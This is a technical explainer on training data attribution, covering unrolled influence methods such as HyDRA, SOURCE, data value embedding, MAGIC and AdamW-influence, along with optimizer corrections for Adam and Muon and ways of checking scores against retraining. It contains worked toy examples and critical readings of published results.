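*HYDRA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) tracks each training example's effect during training instead of retracing the run afterwards. It keeps a vector for each example, with one entry per model parameter, and updates it at every step. The dot product of the final vector with a test example's gradient gives the training example's score for that test example, so developers can choose test examples after training. The vectors take up a lot of memory, and updating them exactly requires a Hessian calculation for each one.

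The fast version of HyDRA sets the Hessian of the training loss to zero. Without momentum or weight decay, the score becomes a sum of gradient similarities, each multiplied by the learning rate, much as in TracIn. But HyDRA uses the test gradient at the end of training, while TracIn uses the test gradient at each step. The first visit to A scores 0.1 × 1.81 = 0.181, between TracIn's 0.2 and the unrolled score of 0.1629.

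Dropping the Hessian made one of Chen and colleagues' experiments 971 times faster, and the fast scores correlated highly with the full ones. They also prove a bound on the error. With a constant learning rate, the bound is L/λ times an upper limit on the size of the full effect, where L limits the curvature and λ here is the strength of weight decay. Weight decay is usually weak compared with the curvature, so the bound allows errors larger than the effect itself. Bae and colleagues found that an accurate Hessian mattered for good results. This fits the derivation, in which the Hessian describes how later data erase or amplify the effects of earlier data.

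### Averaging over stretches of training with SOURCE

Bae and colleagues' own method, SOURCE, keeps the curvature but summarises it. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. A segment of K steps then multiplies a gap in a direction with curvature λ by about e^(−ηKλ), in place of K separate factors. An example used within the segment contributes its average gradient in that direction, multiplied by

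(1 − e^(−ηKλ)) / λ.

With this expression, SOURCE behaves like a simple sum over training steps in flat directions and like an influence function in strongly curved ones. For example, with η = 0.1 and K = 100, the multiplier is about 9.95 when λ is 0.001. This is close to the value of 10 that comes from adding up the learning rates and ignoring later erasure, whereas an influence function without damping would use 1/λ, which is 1,000. When λ is 1, the multiplier is about 1, which matches 1/λ.

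With a single segment, it closely resembles an influence function with damping of 1/(ηK), so the damping no longer needs tuning by hand. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the unrolled effect converges to the influence-function formula if training settles at a local minimum. Unrolling therefore matters most for models whose training stops before reaching one.

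Following an example's effect through later training also matters for models trained in stages, such as a language model pretrained on one dataset and fine-tuned on another. An influence function computed for both datasets together assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both, but fine-tuning may have undone some of the pretraining. SOURCE can treat each stage as a segment and follow a pretraining example's effect through fine-tuning.

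With the six checkpoints used in the experiments, scoring took about six times as much computation as an influence function with the same Hessian approximation. A variant that averages the parameters within each segment takes less. SOURCE estimates an example's average effect over random data orders, so its target differs from TSLOO and it doesn't require a record of when each example was used. Averaging is an advantage for judging data in general, but it means SOURCE gives the same score to two copies of a document that were used at different points in the same segment.

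### Gradient similarity between training examples

Data value embedding, the method of Wang, Song and colleagues, does keep track of individual steps. It replaces each minibatch's Hessian with a matrix built from the gradients of the examples in it. Multiplying this matrix by a vector requires only dot products with those gradients, which turns the long product into a recursion:

embedding of z = ηₛ ∇ℓ(wₛ, z) − ηₛ Σ [∇ℓ(wₜ, y) · ∇ℓ(wₛ, z)] × embedding of y.

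The sum covers every example y used at every later step t. Each later example with a similar gradient reduces the earlier example's initial effect on the parameters. The dot product of the embedding with the final test gradient estimates TSLOO.

Wang, Song and colleagues illustrate this with a text about quantum computing that a language model reads early in training. The text's influence shrinks if many similar texts follow, because the model would have learned the same things without it. It keeps more of its influence if it remains one of the few texts on the subject. TracIn compares each training example only with the test example, so it misses this overlap except where the overlap makes the later texts' gradients smaller.

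The calculation starts at the last step, where the embedding is the learning rate times the gradient. For the second visit to A, that is (−0.09, 0). The gradients at the two visits have a dot product of 0.9, so the first visit's embedding is (−0.1, 0) − 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.09, 0) = (−0.0919, 0). Its estimated TSLOO is 0.1663, which is closer to the true value than 0.1629 only because two errors partly cancel. The gradient-based matrix gives A a curvature of 0.81 instead of 1, and this curvature estimate would fall further as the model fitted A better. Wang, Song and colleagues note that the approximation is particularly common for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models.

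The method stores compressed gradients during training, then goes through them once in reverse order. A running matrix summarises all the later examples, so the method doesn't have to compare every pair of examples. To save more memory, it treats each layer separately, ignoring interactions between layers.

The researchers tested data value embedding on Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of the Pile. The backward pass processed 668 examples per second, compared with 42 for the influence-function method LoGra. This comparison somewhat favors data value embedding, because it had already stored the gradients during training, while LoGra had to recompute them. Both methods needed about 170 gigabytes of disk space. Once the embeddings exist, they work for any test example, so they can be used to study which phases of training mattered most. The formula assumes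 SGD, but AdamW-influence extends the approach to AdamW.

### Differentiating through training exactly

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) estimates a training example's influence without approximating the Hessian. It gives each example a weight, normally 1, that multiplies the example's loss during training. With the starting parameters and data order fixed, the final test loss is a function of these weights, and backpropagation through the whole run gives its exact derivative with respect to each one. To estimate the effect of removing an example, MAGIC multiplies the derivative for that example's weight by −1, since removal lowers the weight from 1 to 0.

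For plain SGD, this derivative is the same quantity that SGD-influence computes when it uses every step and the true Hessians. MAGIC's advance is making the calculation practical for larger models and other optimizers. It can handle Adam because it differentiates through the optimizer's running averages as well as the parameters. Its REPLAY algorithm stores only a few training states at a time and recomputes the others when the backward pass reaches them. For T training steps, it stores about log T states at a time and performs about T + T log T steps.

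In practice, the derivatives for one test example take three to five times as much computation as training the model, so a hundred test examples would take several hundred times as much. However, as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes, the derivatives for one test example predict the effect of removing any subset of the training data.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets from an image classifier's training data, MAGIC's predicted losses had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ones. But even an exact derivative doesn't give the exact effect of removal, because the prediction is a linear extrapolation from the example weights used in training. In the toy run, A's two visits share one weight, and the derivative predicts an effect of 0.3258, which equals the sum of the unrolled estimates but is below the true 0.36195. Consistent with this limitation,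 Ilyas and Engstrom found that the predictions were less accurate when they removed more data.

The method also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, and in many standard training setups it does not. Ilyas and Engstrom could often fix this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but the scores then exclude anything the model learned in those steps. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which applied MAGIC to a model learning mathematical skills, also found that whether the scores were valid depended on the training recipe.

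| Method | Main approximation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| SGD-influence | Adds up separate visits | Parameters from every step, and a backward pass for each test example |
| Accumulative SGD-influence | Treats gradients as changing linearly, but removes every visit together | A Hessian calculation for every training example at every step |
| HyDRA, fast version | Ignores the curvature of the training loss | A full-length vector for each training example |
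| SOURCE | Constant average gradient and curvature within each segment | Gradients and an approximate Hessian at several checkpoints |
| Data value embedding | Builds the curvature from training gradients | A compressed gradient for each example at each step |
| MAGIC | Extends an exact derivative in a straight line | Three to five training runs for each test example |

### When the simpler sum is enough

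TracIn is still a reasonable way to divide up the credit for a run, although unrolling is the method to use for estimating the effect of removing an example. TracIn's credits for the two visits to A add up to 0.371, close to the real fall in test loss of 0.36195, whereas their TSLOO values add up to only 0.3339.

Even for that question, the sum can be a good substitute when little training remains. The product of matrices stays close to I if the total learning rate over the remaining steps, multiplied by the curvature, is much less than 1. The test gradient must also change little over those steps. Both conditions often hold for the last part of a run or for a short fine-tuning run with a low learning rate. The sum is least reliable for comparing early examples with late ones, or common material with rare material.

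Unrolling further doesn't always help, because errors accumulate. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that the error of unrolled scores grows with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps. They also used the scores to select training data, varying how many future steps the calculation covered. Selecting data during training with a small or moderate number of steps often worked as well as or better than scoring everything over the full run. The best number of steps was higher at lower learning rates. Gradient similarity or a few steps of unrolling may therefore be enough for selecting the next batch.

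### When the model shapes its own data

All of these methods replay a fixed sequence of data. In reinforcement learning, a model acts and learns from the rewards it receives, so a change in what it learns can change the data it sees later. The same happens when developers train a language model on answers it generated. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to ask how the final model would change if the learner had not updated on one experience. In replay, the learner still sees the same later data, while in recollection, the changed learner gathers new data from that point on. The two have the same answer when the dataset is fixed.

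A bandit problem is a simple case. A learner repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown chances of a reward. If it had ignored its first reward, it might have chosen differently in the second round and received a different reward. Replay keeps the original second choice anyway. Rege shows that, for a small change in the weight of one experience,

effect with recollection = average replay effect + Σ (change in a future's probability × the result of that future).

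The sum covers every possible sequence of later data. It is zero if the learner cannot affect which sequence occurs, or if every sequence leads to the same result.

The missing term can reverse the sign of an example's estimated effect. Rege proves that in some two-round bandits, the average effect is negative under replay but positive with recollection. The paper attributes this to disappointing results, which can push the learner towards the better option. Replay scores such a result as harmful, but a learner that ignored it would have explored less effectively. This explanation makes sense for learners that respond to failure, but it doesn't fit the update rule in the paper's running example, where a reward of zero leaves the learner unchanged.

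More replay calculations would not solve the problem. Rege constructs environments in which every future has the same probability under the original learner, and a changed learner would respond to each future in the same way, but the true effect still differs. Replay does not show how the probabilities of those futures change when the learner does. This change can be calculated from recorded data if the learner affects the future only through its actions and their probabilities are known. Each recorded future then counts more or less depending on how likely the changed learner would have been to take the same actions. The original learner must also have had some chance of taking every action that the changed one might take.

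When the learning rate is small and the learner keeps a reasonable chance of choosing each option, the gap between the two effects shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so replay is a good approximation. In other cases, one compromise is to let the data respond for a limited number of rounds and replay the rest. Rege interprets recent reinforcement learning methods this way, including *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), which applies TracIn to the model's most recent batch of experience. Studying a short stretch of training leaves less time for the data to change in response, but it cannot show how an early experience affected everything the model encountered later.

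## Correcting the scores for Adam and AdamW

TracIn, In-Run Data Shapley and SGD-influence all assume that a training step moves the parameters directly against the batch gradient. Adam rescales the gradient first, by a different amount for every parameter. Scores derived for SGD can therefore favour the wrong training examples if the model was trained with Adam or AdamW, as most language models are.

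### How rescaling changes the ranking

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. With Gₜ for the average gradient of the minibatch at step t, the update is

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)Gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)Gₜ²

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε).

Squares, roots and divisions apply to each entry separately. Common settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so the first average mostly reflects the last ten or so steps and the second mostly reflects the last thousand or so. Because both averages start at zero, they would be too small early on, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ to get m̂ₜ and v̂ₜ. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. AdamW makes the same step and also subtracts ηₜλwₜ, which pulls the parameters towards zero with a strength set by λ.

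Dividing by √v̂ₜ gives a larger effective learning rate to a parameter whose gradients are usually small. Suppose the two-parameter model is at (0,0) well into a run, and √v̂ is 1 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second. A new training example E has x = (0,1) and y = 0.2. The test gradient is (−2,−2), as before.

| | Gradient | Similarity to test gradient | Rescaled gradient | Similarity after rescaling |
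|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 0) | 2 | (−1, 0) | 2 |
| E | (0, −0.2) | 0.4 | (0, −2) | 4 |

By the SGD formula, A helps five times as much as E, but with Adam, E helps twice as much as A. Actual Adam steps confirm this. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no momentum from earlier steps, a step on A lowers the test loss by about 0.02 and a step on E by about 0.04. The rescaling applies only to the training example's gradient, because the test gradient is the slope of the test loss, which doesn't depend on the optimizer.

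Researchers were adjusting for this before the two methods described below appeared. LESS, a 2024 method for choosing fine-tuning data, adapted TracIn to Adam's second average. TrackStar, published in 2025, divides each gradient by √v̂ before comparing it with others. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) reports that TrackStar's developers found uncorrected scores tended to pick out long texts with large gradients, whether or not they were influential.

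### Why the update doesn't split among examples

An SGD step is a sum with one term per example, so it is easy to divide the credit among the examples. Adam's first moving average can be split the same way, but its second contains the square of the batch gradient. Squaring a sum produces products of different examples' gradients, which can't be attributed to any single example.

The problem is worst at the first step of training. The corrections make m̂ equal to G and v̂ equal to G², so, ignoring ε, every parameter with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly η. Suppose two examples have gradients of −1 and 0.5 for some parameter, and η is 0.1. Alone, the first would raise the parameter by 0.1 and the second would lower it by 0.1. Together they raise it by 0.1, although their separate moves add up to zero. The Shapley value averages each example's effect over the two orders in which they can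 be added, which gives 0.15 to the first and −0.05 to the second. This is impractical for larger batches because they contain too many groups of examples.

The usual way out is to treat the second average as fixed while scoring the batch. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, show that the AdamW update then splits into two parts:

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ ≈ shared shift − ηₜcₜ × average of g / (√v̂ + ε), where cₜ = (1 − β₁)/(1 − β₁ᵗ).

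The shared shift contains the old momentum and the weight decay, which are the same whichever examples are in the batch. The rest is a plain average over the examples' gradients g, with fixed scaling factors. A training example's score for the step is therefore

(ηₜcₜ/b) g′ · [g / (√v̂ + ε)].

The error from holding the second average fixed depends on β₂. If a batch gradient is five times its usual size, including it raises √v̂ by only about 1% when β₂ is 0.999. When β₂ is 0.95, it raises √v̂ by 48%, so holding the average fixed considerably overstates the step. The approximation is also poor at the start of training, when there are few past gradients to average.

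### In-Run Data Shapley for Adam

*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding and colleagues) applies this fixed-state assumption to the Shapley value within each step. This makes the update a sum, so the first-order Shapley value has a closed form, as it does for SGD.

The theorem as printed does not give that formula. With the paper's minus sign removed, it gives the score of example z as

ηₜ g′ · mₜ / (√vₜ + ε).

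This expression has no term specific to z. Both averages describe the whole batch, so every example in it would receive the same score, equal to the predicted effect of the entire step. The formula works as a score for z only if mₜ and vₜ are separate averages for each example, which Adam doesn't keep. The example's own gradient does appear in the paper's appendix, which is the better starting point for an implementation.

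The appendix derives the linearized ghost approximation by expanding 1/(√vₜ + ε) around its value before the step, multiplying the expansion by the first average, and dropping every term that contains more than one factor of the example's gradient. Dropping those terms also removes the whole correction for the change in vₜ, leaving the fixed-state score above plus a history term for the old momentum.

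An individual score should not include the history term, because the old momentum moves the parameters whether or not z joins the group and so cancels out of z's marginal contribution. Including it doesn't change the ranking within a batch, but the term varies from step to step and can change how examples from different batches rank over the run. Without it, the scores don't add up to the full drop in loss, because they omit the part of each step that comes from earlier examples' gradients. With β₁ = 0.9 and steady gradients, that part is nine tenths of the step.

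Rescaling also complicates the ghost dot-product. In the earlier two-by-two layer, one gradient had rows (3, −1) and (6, −2), the other had rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), and their similarity was 8. If Adam's scaling multiplies the top-right entry by 10 and leaves the others alone, the similarity becomes 6 − 20 + 6 − 2 = −10, but the ghost dot-product, (h · h′) × (e · e′), is still 8. A program can instead build the rescaled test gradient once per layer and multiply it by each training example's h and e. This avoids forming the training gradients, but it takes about as many operations as another forward pass through the layer.

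The reported overhead is smaller than that suggests. On the small GPT-2, with batches of 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, the ghost version processed 87.85 examples per second, compared with 92.41 for ordinary AdamW training. Peak memory rose by less than 1 MB. Computing a separate gradient and Adam update for each example reduced the speed to 25.58 examples per second and raised peak memory from about 5.2 to 13 GB.

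### How badly do SGD scores fit an Adam run?

The paper reports four correlations as evidence against using SGD scores for Adam, and they range from almost nothing to fairly high.

| Correlation | Quantities compared |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | Retraining-based Data Shapley values under SGD and under Adam |
| 0.11 | Either SGD-based scores and true contributions under Adam (abstract and figure caption), or scores from separate SGD and Adam runs (main text) |
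| 0.74 | SGD-based scores and true changes in utility, according to the introduction; no reported experiment has this result |
| 0.84 | SGD-based scores and the loss changes from actual one-step Adam updates, within one run |

Only the last comparison clearly measures how well the SGD formula works as a substitute during Adam training. In the same test, the Adam-aware scores had a correlation of 0.999 and stayed above 0.96 at every learning rate tried from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³. The correction clearly helps, but a correlation of 0.84 for the SGD scores doesn't support the abstract's claim that they are ineffective for a model trained with Adam, at least over single steps.

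The figure of 0.06 comes from comparing two sets of models that learned differently, so it is weak evidence about either formula. Some of the disagreement may also come from noise in the retraining-based values rather than from the optimizer. *MathaMAGICal* compared the rankings of identical blocks of training text across runs that differed in seed, batch size or optimizer, and found rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Changing the seed can therefore change a ranking as much as changing the optimizer. Repeating the Shapley calculation with Adam and a new seed would show how much of the disagreement is due to the optimizer.

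The correlation of 0.999 is for the Adam formula before the ghost approximation. The ghost scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the exact scores, but this fell to 0.75 in a test limited to the first ten steps, where the fixed-state assumption is weakest. All of these tests concern immediate effects. The paper's pruning and paraphrase experiments separately test whether the scores are useful.

### Carrying a change through both averages

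A score for one step also misses most of an example's effect under Adam. A's gradient enters the first average with a weight of 0.1 at the step that uses A, then keeps moving the parameters at later steps, with a weight that shrinks by a tenth each time. In the two-parameter model, A's immediate push on the first parameter is 0.01. Ignoring curvature and changes in scaling, the push adds up to 0.065 after ten steps and approaches 0.1 in the long run. For most of training, including these later steps multiplies every example's score by about the same factor, but training ends before the last few batches have their full effect, and a changing learning rate alters the factor.

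The second average decays more slowly. An outlier with a huge gradient raises √v̂, which shortens the steps for the affected parameters over roughly the next thousand updates. The outlier can therefore reduce what the model learns from other examples, an effect that doesn't occur in SGD.

AdamW-influence, which Deng and colleagues introduced in their study of unrolled scores, includes both effects. Its target is TSLOO, the change in final test loss after removing an example from one step. Under SGD, removal amounts to a single push on the parameters. Under AdamW it also changes both averages, so the method perturbs the batch gradient and works out what follows. It subtracts a small fraction of the example's gradient from Gₜ and computes how fast everything else changes. Extending those rates to a full removal gives, for an example with gradient g in a batch of b,

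dm = −(1 − β₁) g/b

dv = −2(1 − β₂) Gₜ × g/b

dw = −ηₜ(D × dm̂ − S × dv̂).

Here dm, dv and dw are the changes in the two averages and the parameters, and hats again mark the corrected versions. The factor D = 1/(√v̂ + ε) is the familiar rescaling. S = m̂ / [2√v̂(√v̂ + ε)²] describes how a change in the second average alters the step. (The paper's displayed formula for the immediate change in the parameters omits the factors 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂, but its algorithm includes them.)

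At each later step, the changed parameters change the batch gradient by H dw, where H is the Hessian of that batch's loss. That change enters both averages, which also keep a share of their earlier changes:

dm ← β₁ dm + (1 − β₁) H dw

dv ← β₂ dv + 2(1 − β₂) Gₜ × H dw

dw ← (1 − ηₜλ) dw − ηₜ(D × dm̂ − S × dv̂).

The last line uses the updated dm and dv. After the final step, the dot product of dw with the test gradient estimates TSLOO. Setting both β's and the weight decay to zero and removing the rescaling recovers the SGD formula.

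Following every example forward would take too long, so Deng and colleagues make one backward pass through the training record. They build H from the gradients in each batch, as data value embedding does, but track three quantities per parameter instead of one, which triples the working memory and computation. Random projection would mix parameters that Adam scales separately, so the method instead keeps a random subset of the parameters, the same one at every step. For the language models, Deng and colleagues averaged the scores from ten such subsets.

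### Accuracy against TSLOO

To test the method, Deng and colleagues measured TSLOO directly and compared it with the estimates by Spearman correlation. They used 200 examples for each of two small image classifiers and 50 for each language model. Their baseline, which they call SGD-influence, is the efficient version that Wang, Song and colleagues developed as data value embedding. AdamW trained all of these models:

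| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | 10⁻⁴ | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 10⁻⁴ | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
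| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

AdamW-influence did better in every row, and on the language models it nearly doubled or more than doubled the correlation. The relative gains can be misleading, though. The largest, 500%, was for the convolutional network at the highest learning rate, where the correlation rose from 0.015 to 0.090 and neither ranking was of much use. Matching the optimizer still leaves a sizeable error at high learning rates.

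The runs were also short and used little data. GPT-2 trained for three epochs on 512 blocks of 128 tokens, and Llama for one epoch on 512 instructions. When GPT-2 trained on four times as much text, the correlation at the highest learning rate was 0.327, compared with 0.158 for the SGD formula.

The reverse experiment is the best evidence that matching the score to the optimizer matters. When SGD trained the fully connected network at a learning rate of 10⁻³, SGD-influence reached 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047. AdamW-influence is therefore no safer than SGD-influence as a default when the optimizer is unknown. The two scores differ in both rescaling and the treatment of momentum, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain would have come from simply dividing by √v̂.

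### Muon and other newer optimizers

Muon treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole, keeping a running average of it and approximately setting all the average's singular values (how much it stretches space in different directions) to 1. Suppose the average is a two-by-two matrix with 3 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An ideal Muon step replaces both diagonal entries with 1. Adding an example whose gradient has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere changes the 3 but not the step, so the example has no immediate effect, however well its gradient matches the test gradient.

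Wang, Ouyang and colleagues handle Muon much as they handle AdamW. They compute its transformation once from a reference gradient and apply the resulting matrix to every example's gradient. Muon's matrix mixes gradient entries, so scoring takes more computation. They say the computation for their compression step scales with the number of a layer's inputs times its outputs for Muon, but only with inputs plus outputs for AdamW. The AdamW figure looks too low, because Adam has a separate scaling factor for every weight.

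Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi derive a more faithful Muon score from the local derivative of the ideal step, which correctly ignores changes that only affect stretching, but their experiments used an approximation that takes less compute and does not ignore them. They also cover Lion, which uses only the sign of each averaged entry, so an example has an immediate effect only if it flips a sign. When they selected data for a model trained with Muon, AdamW-style scores worked better than the Muon-style ones. This shows that a score designed for the optimizer need not be the best one for choosing data, but not that AdamW scores describe Muon's training better, since the Muon scores were approximate and each configuration ran with one seed.

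MAGIC differentiates through training itself, so it needs no separate formula for each optimizer. *MathaMAGICal* tested this approach, including with Muon, and found it reliable only over short stretches of training.

### What to log during training

A developer who may want influence scores later should record more than the parameters:

- For every step, the examples in the minibatch, the step number and the learning rate.
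- The values of β₁, β₂, ε and λ, whether the loss is a sum or an average over the batch, and which optimizer updates which parameters. Muon runs typically use AdamW for embeddings and biases.
- The factor by which gradient clipping shortened the batch gradient, if training used clipping. Deng and colleagues' derivation has no term for it, although their Llama runs clipped gradients.
- Both running averages with each checkpoint, saved at the same moment as the parameters. For the small GPT-2, this increases a checkpoint from about 0.5 to 1.5 gigabytes.
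- For AdamW-influence, both averages, the batch gradient and each example's gradient at every step, for the chosen subset of parameters, along with a record of which parameters those are.

Rescaled TracInCP scores need only the second average from each checkpoint. If it is missing, often because the developer released only the model's weights, averaging the squared gradients of a few hundred minibatches at the checkpoint gives a rough substitute. The minibatches should be the same size as in training, because averaging over more examples cancels more noise and makes the squared gradients smaller.

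## Checking the scores against retraining

Even when a program computes TracIn scores exactly as defined, the scores may poorly predict what happens when someone deletes data and retrains the model. Users therefore need to know both whether the computed scores match the definition and whether those scores predict the change they care about.

Without retraining the model, researchers can check whether the scores match their definition. On a sample of steps, they can compare the sum of the batch's scores with the actual drop in test loss. They can also compare similarities computed from projected gradients with those from full gradients, and scores from five checkpoints with scores from fifty. These comparisons catch mistakes such as a reversed sign, but a matching total is weak evidence that the individual scores are right, because dividing each drop equally among the examples would give the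 same total. To test the individual scores, researchers can rerun a single step without one example and measure the test loss right after that step.

Checking the prediction requires deciding which change to the training data to predict. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish removing a document, changing its weight slightly, and replacing the whole mixture of data. An estimate of the effect of one of these changes doesn't justify a conclusion about another.

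### Replaying the run without one example

The most direct test of an unrolled score is to measure TSLOO, the effect of leaving an example out of one step:

1. Train once, and record the starting parameters, the order of the examples and every random seed.
2. Choose 50 to 200 training examples at random, not just the ones with high scores.
3. For each one, replay the run from the step that used it, leaving it out of that step and changing nothing else. Record the final loss on each test example.
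4. For each test example, compute the Spearman correlation between the scores and the changes in loss, then average the correlations.

Replaying the run once with nothing removed is a useful check because GPU calculations are not always repeatable. If the final loss changes, measured effects smaller than that change can't be distinguished from noise. Replays start halfway through the run on average, so testing 50 examples takes about as much computation as 25 full runs.

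If training used an example several times, the tester must also choose whether to remove one use or all of them. Wang, Song and colleagues tried both on a small MNIST network trained for three epochs, removing examples either from the last epoch or from all three. Scores from data value embedding correlated strongly with the measured effects in both cases. Influence functions give the same score for both kinds of removal, and their correlation with the measured effects was very weak. Removal from the last epoch is the easier test because errors have little remaining training over which to build up.

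### Removing the top-scored group

Removing a group of examples produces a larger effect than removing one, and it is closer to what most users plan to do. This check involves sorting the training set by score, removing the top k examples, retraining, and measuring how much worse the model does on the test example. The same steps are repeated for several values of k and several seeds, and for random groups of the same size.

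The random groups matter because removing data can hurt a model regardless of which examples are removed. *MathaMAGICal* used such a control, although it removed whole types of data instead of the highest-scoring examples. The researchers continued training a model that was learning arithmetic, each time leaving out 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks of text. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 held-out problems, compared with 148 when the missing blocks were random. Removing web text seemed to help the model solve 15 more problems, but it also raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50% to 57%, which alone could explain the gain.

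A group test covers only the top of the ranking, so a method can pass by finding a few obvious cases. The test can also fail a method that assigns credit well. If the model learned a fact from a hundred near-identical examples, removing the ten with the highest scores may change almost nothing.

The tail patch, a test that takes less compute than retraining, trains the finished model a little more on the top-scored examples and measures how much better it predicts the test text. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) supports this test with full retraining after removing the top 20, 50 or 100 examples, but for only four test texts. Because the tail patch measures the effect of training the finished model on more of the same data, it is better for screening attribution methods than for predicting the effect of deleting examples.

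### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the whole ranking by training on random subsets. It comes from work on datamodels, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as linear regressions that predict a model's output from which examples were in its training set. *Daunce* (2025) sets out the usual procedure, which amounts to this:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
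2. Train a model on each subset, preferably with several seeds, and record the average loss on the test example.
3. For each subset, add up the scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between these sums and the measured results, and average it over test examples. With the sign convention used here, a higher sum should go with a lower loss.

An LDS of 1 means that the scores rank the subsets perfectly, and 0 is what random scores would get on average.

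If the toy training set contains two copies of A, plus B and E (x = (0,1), y = 0.2), there are six ways to pick half of the examples. The table compares two sets of scores. The first is the learning rate times the gradient similarity at the starting point (0,0), which is 0.2 for each copy of A, −0.2 for B and 0.04 for E. The second is the exact leave-one-out effect in the full set, which is 0 for each copy of A, −0.66 for B and 1.02 for E.

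| Subset | Sum of gradient scores | Sum of leave-one-out effects | Test loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies of A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One copy of A, and E (two subsets) | 0.24 | 1.02 | 0.32 |
| One copy of A, and B (two subsets) | 0 | −0.66 | 2 |
| B and E | −0.16 | 0.36 | 2.88 |

The gradient scores rank the subset with both copies of A first, although the second copy adds nothing. They order the other subsets correctly, and their LDS is 0.82. The leave-one-out effects are exact but get only 0.64. They are zero for each copy of A because removing one from the full set leaves the other, but half-size subsets often don't contain both.

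With subsets of three examples, the result reverses. Each subset then leaves out exactly one example, so the leave-one-out effects get a perfect 1 while the gradient scores fall to 0.33. Subset size can therefore determine which method scores higher. Someone who plans to delete 1% of the data should look for an LDS measured with 1% removed.

The number of subsets matters too. *MathaMAGICal* reports LDS values of 0.22 and 0.17 for two full training runs, but with only 12 subsets each, neither was distinguishable from chance. LDS compares only ranks, so a high value doesn't show that the predicted changes are the right size.

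### How gradient similarity compares with other methods

TracIn and plain gradient dot products have done poorly in published comparisons. TRAK, a competing method, approximates the trained model as a linear one, compresses the gradients by random projection and averages the scores over several models. *TRAK* (2023) reports a better trade-off between LDS and computation than every other method it tested, including TracIn. TRAK's scores also correlated with those of datamodels, while the scores from TracIn, influence functions and GAS did not.

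More recent results are below. MAGIC differentiates through the whole training run, EK-FAC is an influence-function method, and Grad-Dot is the gradient dot product at a single checkpoint.

| Test | Gradient similarity | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| LDS on small GPT-2-style models learning arithmetic, over short stretches of training | Grad-Dot: near 0 | MAGIC: 0.57 to 0.99 |
| LDS on the image classifier ResNet-9, CIFAR-10, 1% removed | Not reported | MAGIC: 0.96; best of TRAK and EK-FAC: 0.25 |
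| LDS on the language model Gemma-2B, instruction data, 1% removed | Not reported | MAGIC: 0.97; TRAK and EK-FAC: no better than chance |
| Finding the source of a made-up fact, Qwen3.5-4B | TracIn and Grad-Dot: below 0.35 | TRAK: about 0.9, falling below 0.1 as documents per fact increased; EK-FAC: 0.70, falling to 0.45; SOURCE: below 0.35 |
| Drop in factual accuracy after removing the top documents and retraining | Grad-Dot: 7% | TRAK: 8%; EK-FAC: 30% |

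The first row comes from *MathaMAGICal*, the next two from Ilyas and Engstrom, and the last two from *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*.

Many comparisons put TracIn at a disadvantage that is easy to miss. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) and *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) report results for "TracIn" computed from the final checkpoint alone. This is really Grad-Dot, and it loses the main advantage of following the training run. The number of checkpoints used therefore matters when deciding whether to rely on a published TracIn result.

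MAGIC's lead also depends partly on what is being predicted. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the seed and the data order, then predicted how that particular run would have changed, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC are meant to predict the average over many runs. MAGIC also failed on full runs with 86 million parameters. *MathaMAGICal* reports that the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step as the calculation moved backwards through training. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, beyond the range of ordinary 32-bit numbers, and almost 45% of the scores came out infinite or undefined. Clipping the derivative made the scores finite, but their LDS was close to chance. But on a model with 152 million parameters, MAGIC's LDS was at least 0.86 in all four of the 100-step stretches tested.

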